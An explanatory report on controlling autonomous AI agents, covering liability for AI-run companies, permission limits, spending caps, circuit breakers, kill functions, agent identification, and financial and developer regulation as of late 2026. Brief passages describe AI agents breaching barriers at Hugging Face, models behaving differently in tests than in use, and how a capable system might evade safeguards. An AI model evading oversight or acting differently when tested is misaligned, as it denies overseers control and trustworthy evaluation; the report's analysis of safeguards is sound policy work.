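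The bill is not law. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended it before senators on 24 June, saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra (2026), *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The debate then stalled and restarted in August (Ybarra (2026), *Senado*), and the bill was still in committee in late September. It is not among the 11 matters that Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) lists for Congress's special session in December. Congress can consider only those matters during that session (El Litoral (2026), *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira*).

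The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that AI-run companies would leave nobody clearly accountable, and that an AI system can't go to prison. Milei replies in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026) that if AI-run firms are riskier, their victims have even more need of a company with identifiable assets to claim against. He adds that an AI-run firm would probably be more cautious than a human executive, because Harari himself compares an AI's bankruptcy to death.

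Milei is right that victims need assets to claim against, but a company's founders decide how much to put into it. With $10 million in assets, an automated company would save only 1% × $10 million = $100,000 a year by buying the $50 million safeguard. The comparison with death has the same weakness, because if a $10 million loss would destroy a company, a loss a thousand times larger would be no worse for it.

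The people involved could be hard to hold responsible too. The legal commentary *Algocracia y DAO* says that under the bill's rules for decentralised organisations, the administrator is liable for intentional harm, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the company's statutes or its instructions. The AI might cause harm by mistake without the administrator having done any of these things. Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, quotes the lawyer Pablo Serdán, who says it would be complicated to attribute an algorithm's decision to a human, even a named one. The proposal that inspired the bill, by the technology executive Emiliano Kargieman, included insurance, an off switch and a human committee jointly liable for the company's debts. A critic quoted by Pessarini says the bill leaves these details out. Adding the insurance and the committee would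 answer much of the objection about assets.

### Losses that no payment can make good

Liability rules deter owners by threatening to make them pay damages, but the threat is empty for the largest losses. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, and no company could pay even a tenth of that. Money also helps victims only while there is an economy in which to spend it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no claimant, court or defendant, so the owner's expected damages for causing it are zero. The prospect of dying too should deter the owner more than any fine, but people take such risks when they think the risks are small or expect a rival to take them anyway. If people instead lost control gradually, through millions of lawful decisions to delegate to AI, there might be nobody to sue.

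In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making owners pay for catastrophic risks in advance. He argues that when an AI system does harm that its owner can pay for, and the accident could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect that risk. Suppose a weakness in one type of agent creates a 0.01% chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million a year. The weakness also causes an average of 20 smaller accidents a year, each doing $1 million of damage. If courts add $5 million in punitive damages to each award, owners pay an extra $100 million a year, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe. An owner that makes the weakness half as likely to cause accidents can expect to pay half as much.

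American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would require a change in the law. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the actual damages would rarely be constitutional. The five-to-one ratio in the example is within that limit, but the ratio would have to be a hundred to one if only one small accident happened each year. Judges would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ enormously. The method depends on frequent small accidents with the same cause as the catastrophe. A highly capable system might have very few, which would leave courts almost no cases in which to award the damages.

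In a 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell argued that safety rules set in advance have an advantage over lawsuits when those who do harm could not pay for it or might escape being sued. Both would be true of a civilisational loss. He also saw an advantage in lawsuits, because owners usually know more than regulators about the risks they run. That advantage would shrink if an owner could not understand its own system.

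## Rules and safeguards that limit the spread of harm

The simplest safety rule to set in advance for an AI agent limits what it can do without asking.

### Limits on an agent's authority

The bank's lending agent needs to read company accounts and propose cancellations, but it doesn't need access to the payroll or the power to change its own limits. In security engineering, the principle of least privilege is that each program gets only the access its task requires. Limiting access doesn't improve the agent's decisions, but it reduces the damage a bad one can do. A column at ITWeb argues that when an agent seems to have "gone rogue", investigators should look first for excessive permissions, exposed credentials and weak supervision, because people gave the system its access.

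A cap limits the total harm. When the agent wrongly cancelled 20 credit lines a minute, 1,200 businesses lost their credit because it took an hour to stop it. A cap of 50 cancellations a day would have limited that number to 50, however slowly the night shift responded. The cap has to apply to running totals, though. If only payments above $10,000 need approval, an agent can make 100 payments of $9,900 and spend $990,000 without any approval. The cap also has to be enforced by software that can block the agent's orders, unlike Knight Capital's $2 million limit, which couldn't block anything. Even with this cap at each bank, 100 banks with the same faulty model could still cancel 5,000 credit lines in a day, so the system as a whole needs its own cap.

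A delay before an irreversible action gives people time to catch a mistake, but it only postpones the harm if nobody reviews the decision in that time. Delay can also cost money. Suppose the bank holds 1,000 cancellations for a day, of which 990 are right and ten are wrong. Delaying each justified cancellation costs the bank $200 because a failing borrower draws more money in the meantime, for a total of $198,000. Each wrongful cancellation would cost a customer $50,000. The delay therefore prevents more loss than it causes if staff catch at least four of the ten mistakes.

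Most financial firms still restrict their AI agents fairly tightly. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October survey by two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. About 80% of firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents can move.

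### Restricting control instead of intelligence

Governments could instead try to limit how capable AI systems become. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that this is the wrong priority. Luuk describes three ways a system can affect the world: by combining intelligence, knowledge and control; by combining existing know-how with control; or through control alone. All three require control, meaning the set of actions the system can carry out, so even a brilliant system does nothing if it can't act. A stupid system with enough authority can still do great damage, as Knight's trading program did.

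Luuk tests the idea with a simulated agent that searches for useful discoveries among many false leads. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the agent picks the best available idea. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction *r* of the ideas are useful. Its chance of a useful pick is therefore

β + (1 − β)*r*.

If one idea in ten is useful, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds on 91% of picks and one with β = 0.1 on 19%, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this advantage rises toward a limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Intelligence also doesn't shorten the tests. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a physical laboratory, even a perfect searcher needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

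Luuk then made ten of the steps require a slow authorisation. In the digital version, the advantage of a superintelligent agent over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8. For example, if the superintelligent agent needs 10 hours and the ordinary one needs 100, a 50-hour approval raises these to 60 and 150 hours, which cuts the advantage from 10 times to 2.5. Luuk concludes that such barriers hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately. That is true of the ratio, but both agents in this example lose the same 50 hours, and the owner mainly needs to know whether 60 hours is long enough to notice a problem.

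The ceiling of nine also follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence as choosing well from a given list. A system that thought of better ideas, or found a quicker test, could exceed that ceiling. Luuk accepts that the simulation illustrates the argument rather than modelling real AI systems, and that it leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

Controls on an agent are weakest in purely digital settings, where it may get round a barrier and act before anyone responds. Luuk's examples include machine-speed financial transfers, which are close to what the bank's agent does. The proposed remedy is to put "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or the approval of several people before a critical action.

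Lowering intelligence slowed the simulated agents in every scenario, but Luuk argues that governments should limit control without also lowering intelligence. According to the paper, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence in time if AI improved very fast, and limits on control would have time to work if it improved slowly. A deliberately weakened system would also be less useful, and somebody else would build a stronger one. This is a good argument for setting up limits on control early, but it doesn't establish that they are enough without limits on capability, and a government could adopt both.

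### Circuit breakers and kill functions

Stock exchanges have the longest experience of automatic limits. A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices cross a preset threshold, so that people have time to find out what is happening. The main American rules and China's short-lived one are:

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US, whole market, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
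| US, whole market, level 2 | It falls 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
| US, whole market, level 3 | It falls 20% | Market closes for the day |
| US, most large companies' shares | Price stays for 15 seconds at a limit, usually 5% from its recent average | Five-minute pause in that share |
| China, January 2016, first level | CSI 300 index moves 5% | 15-minute halt |
| China, January 2016, second level | It moves 7% | Market closes for the day |

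American regulators lowered the market-wide thresholds and introduced limits on single shares after the older market-wide rule failed to interrupt the flash crash of 2010.

China's stock market circuit breaker first operated on 4 January 2016. The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5%, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within minutes of the market reopening, the index was down 7%, and trading stopped for the day. On 7 January the index hit both thresholds within half an hour of the opening, after about 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

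Economists call the rush to trade before a halt the magnet effect. Suppose a trader will lose $4 a share if the market closes before she can sell, and selling early costs her $1. She should sell once the chance of a closure exceeds 25%. Her sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which makes a closure more likely and gives other traders more reason to sell. A rule meant to interrupt a cascade of selling can therefore add to it. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) showed in a mathematical model that, as the price approaches the threshold, a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and increase the chance of reaching it.

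But the effect of a circuit breaker depends on its design. The American one halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the index never reached the second threshold. On the worst of those days it still closed about 12% down, so the halt didn't prevent the fall. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though the exchanges were judging their own rule. China's second threshold was only two percentage points beyond its first, compared with six in the United States, so traders who came back from the first halt had good reason to fear being unable to sell. Chinese investors were also worried about the economy and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the breaker was probably not the only cause of the rush to sell.

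AI traders would know the threshold exactly and could exit the market faster than people. The simulated traders that learned to coordinate through price triggers might also use a public threshold to coordinate. Nobody has tested this in a real market.

A kill function cancels all of one firm's outstanding orders, so it works on that firm instead of the whole market. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one that works immediately at every trading venue, along with monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. In the United States, brokers must have controls that block orders above preset financial limits from reaching the market. That rule was already in force when Knight lost its $460 million, and the SEC punished the firm for breaking it. A kill function would have helped Knight only if someone had used it quickly, because it cancels pending orders but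 can't undo purchases the firm has already made.

### Pausing agents outside exchanges

Trading on an exchange is unusually easy to halt because every order passes through the exchange, everyone can see the price, and the exchange has clear authority to stop trading. By contrast, an agent that manages loans, writes software or buys supplies may use dozens of services, and no single number shows that something is wrong.

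The closest equivalent would be a limit on the rate of some action, enforced by a system the agent has to use. Suppose the lending agent normally cancels about 20 credit lines a day, varying only by chance. It would cancel 40 or more in a day about once in 50 years, so a breaker set at 40 would rarely interrupt normal work. But in a recession, many borrowers get into trouble together. The breakers at all 100 banks might then trip in the same week, although most of the cancellations were justified.

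Several parties could trigger a wider pause. The developer could halt every copy of its model on its own servers, a payment network could hold payments that agents had started, and a cloud provider could suspend the agents' accounts. Each of these steps would also stop useful work, and none would be certain to reach a downloaded model. A regulator could order a halt where the law allows it, but would probably need hours to gather the facts.

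In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could make a crisis worse by responding alike to the same trigger. She suggested exploring whether regulators need a way to restrict or halt trading across the whole market when defective AI models set off a collapse. The Bank has not made this a rule.

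Such a pause must also leave the system in a safe state. When an exchange halts trading, traders keep what they own and wait. If a government paused every agent that ran payrolls, workers would go unpaid and some would miss their rent. A circuit breaker for those agents would have to distinguish routine payments from unusual ones and hold only the unusual ones.

### Separation, spare systems and stress tests

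Separating systems lowers the branching ratio, so each failure causes fewer others. If a fault in a bank's lending system can't reach its payment system, customers can still pay their suppliers while engineers repair the fault. Separation also requires duplicate equipment and slows the exchange of information.

Breeden suggested going further for financial firms. One bank might take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as a Ukrainian programme has aimed to allow since 2022. Important firms might need a completely separate backup, or the ability to rebuild their core systems from scratch. A backup is much less useful if it shares software with the main system. Suppose the main system is down on 1% of days and the backup on 5%. If they fail independently, both are down at once on 0.05% of days. If a fifth of the main system's failures come from software they share, and so take down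 the backup too, both are down on about 0.24% of days, nearly five times as many.

The same reasoning applies to suppliers, and this is one of the few areas with binding rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to assess how much they depend on any one technology supplier and plan how they would leave it. European financial supervisors can also inspect suppliers they designate as critical. But switching AI suppliers does little for a bank if the alternatives make the same mistakes, as tests of language models suggest they often do.

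Stress tests look for such weaknesses in advance, and they work best if they include how firms' actions affect one another. Suppose a fall in prices costs each of ten banks $1 billion. Three of them have to sell assets if they lose more than $0.9 billion, and the other seven if they lose more than $1.2 billion. A test that counted only the initial losses would find three banks in trouble. But if the three banks' sales cost each of the others another $0.3 billion, those seven will have lost $1.3 billion each and will have to sell too.

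The Bank of England has run tests with several rounds of this kind. In April it rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that its approach to AI was "wait-and-see", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Its Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, puts AI agents in charge of simulated portfolios to find out which design features cause herding. Breeden also mentioned evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, which is a serious problem for any such test.

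### Finding out which agent acted

No one can stop or question the owner of an AI agent they can't identify. In July, Hugging Face's staff fought off an intrusion by AI agents without knowing that the agents belonged to OpenAI. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers that show when an AI agent is acting, real-time monitoring of what agents do, and logs that investigators can examine afterwards.

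In banking, an agent's payment order could carry a digitally signed certificate that identifies the agent and the customer it acts for, and sets a spending limit. The receiving bank would check the signature, refuse any payment above the limit and keep a record. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has raised related questions, including who is liable when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Some financial firms have restricted other companies' agents from using customer accounts at all.

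Logs would also help the courts. The builder who could not prove which of four firms' agents had ruined him might win his case if the records showed where the mistake began. But the logs would not show why a superintelligence made the decision or whether the decision was wrong.

Identification has two weaknesses. Criminals won't label their agents honestly, so services would have to distinguish agents from people and refuse or restrict any agent without a valid certificate. Detailed logs of what agents do also reveal what their users do. Chan and colleagues warn that such records could reduce privacy and give power to whoever holds them.

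### What financial authorities now ask of firms

The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis, coordinates financial regulation between countries. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that in June 2026 the board published a draft of 12 recommended practices for firms that use AI, including human approval for high-risk actions such as large transactions. The draft also suggested that firms might treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel rules to them.

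The FSB dropped that suggestion from the final version on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* quotes the replacement, that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change was sensible because personnel rules rely on staff knowing things nobody has written down, such as that a shopkeeper doesn't hire a security guard without permission. In the final version, the FSB also asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports the FSB's warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, so a limit that was safe when it was set may later become unsafe.

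The June draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes its practices as a "menu" and not an international standard, so they are not binding. National regulators can turn the practices into rules, and can already punish firms that break existing law.

Breeden's speech may mark a change at the Bank of England. Seers points out in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* that the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden said that regulators had not designed their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". Her doubts about human approval are compatible with the FSB's triggers, since a firm can ask people to approve the riskiest 1% of actions even if they could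 never approve them all.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that shared technologies and providers are linking financial firms more closely, and cites recent incidents as evidence that AI agents are hard to control, whether they act alone or in groups. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers agents to have a limited role in critical financial functions, and wants safeguards to be strengthened as agents gain authority. For now, regulators are more worried about cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has told firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once.

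### Laws for the developers of the largest models

Rules for banks don't reach a fault inside a model that thousands of other companies use. A few governments therefore regulate the developers too.

The EU's AI Act imposes the strictest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

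California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours. Illinois has also legislated on incident reporting and audits.

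A report made after 72 hours is too late to stop a cascade that lasts 45 minutes, but it can prevent the next one. Suppose 100 banks use the same model, one discovers a fault, and each of the others has a 1% chance a day of running into it. About 14 of the others will already have had the same failure if a warning reaches them after 15 days, compared with about three if it reaches them after three days. The report helps only if the authority that receives it quickly warns the other banks.

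The penalties also differ in size. For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation. California's law may still have an effect through publicity and because companies can be held accountable for breaking the safety plans they publish.

Audits can catch failures that a developer might not notice or admit. An outside auditor can check whether the company tested a model as it said it would. But an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company pays for the audit, and one who can't understand the model can confirm only that the company followed its procedures.

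### Voluntary promises and pacing

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for oversight. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the loss of the government's goodwill.

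Amodei had proposed something more ambitious on 12 September. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on how fast to advance, and cooperation among countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, but neither promise limits how fast either company may advance.

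Pacing would affect all four premises of the control argument, because it would give people more time to improve instructions, checks, stopping and separation before systems become more capable. But each company gains if it alone keeps going, which is the same difficulty the 100 banks faced. An agreement would therefore need a way to detect cheating, and evaluators inside the companies could provide part of it. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic showed that outsiders can examine a company closely, though Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence.

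Companies that agree to release products more slowly could also use the agreement to keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals. Competition law might forbid such an agreement unless the government approves it. US approval looks unlikely for now, since Trump said in late September that he would never "stifle" AI.

On 25 September, after their presidents met, the United States and China announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They planned a further exchange by November. The announcement set no limits on either country's systems and gave nobody the power to enforce any. The channel could still be useful in an emergency. If AI agents from one country attacked a power grid in the other, officials would need to find out quickly whether a government had ordered the attack or a company had lost control of its agents.

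In December 2026, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Binding? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties | Yes | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |
| FSB's 12 practices | No | Nobody, unless national regulators adopt them |
| White House Accord | No | Nobody |
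| Amodei's pacing proposal | No | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue | No | Nobody |

### Cost, capture and evasion

All these safeguards cost money, and people who would have benefited from the AI bear some of the cost. If a bank paid $5 for a person to approve each of 10,000 daily decisions, it would spend about $18 million a year. Approving only the riskiest 1% would cost about $180,000. This saving supports the FSB's risk-based triggers, provided the bank can tell which decisions are risky. Too much caution also has risks, as the FSB warns that firms that avoid AI may be worse at detecting cyberattacks. Luuk expects commercial pressure to push firms towards less caution, with broad permissions and weaker approvals.

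Another objection is that powerful companies will shape the rules to suit themselves (regulatory capture). The ITWeb column argues that firms promising extraordinary technology can present themselves as indispensable advisers on governing it, and that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from insecure products and concentrated power. The accord gives this some support, since the companies signed it and no outsider can enforce it. Strict rules can also protect large firms, because an annual compliance cost of $2 million is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% for one with $10 million. For this reason, California applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, though a small company could also build a dangerous model. The column recommends independent testing, incident reports, penalties for preventable failures, and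 a role for workers, affected communities and elected representatives in setting priorities. The objection applies less to narrow permissions than to most rules, since they make sense whether or not superintelligence arrives.

Companies may also avoid the rules. A developer can train a model just below the EU's threshold, move to another country, or release the model for anyone to download. The threshold is set in computing power, which is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it will miss more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Rules on how AI is used are harder to avoid in these ways, because a bank in London has to obey British regulators whichever model it runs, and a payment network can refuse an agent's order without knowing how the agent was trained.

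The hardest evasion to prevent would be by the AI system itself. If every complex system has a flaw that leads to full control, and a superintelligence would always find it, then caps, certificates and breakers would all fail, and Luuk accepts that safety would depend entirely on the system's goals. Luuk replies that the system would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before people respond. Whether it could do so depends on how people built the safeguards. The July breach is evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents, though far short of superintelligence, got through barriers that OpenAI had thought adequate, but they could do so only because warnings were missed for weeks.
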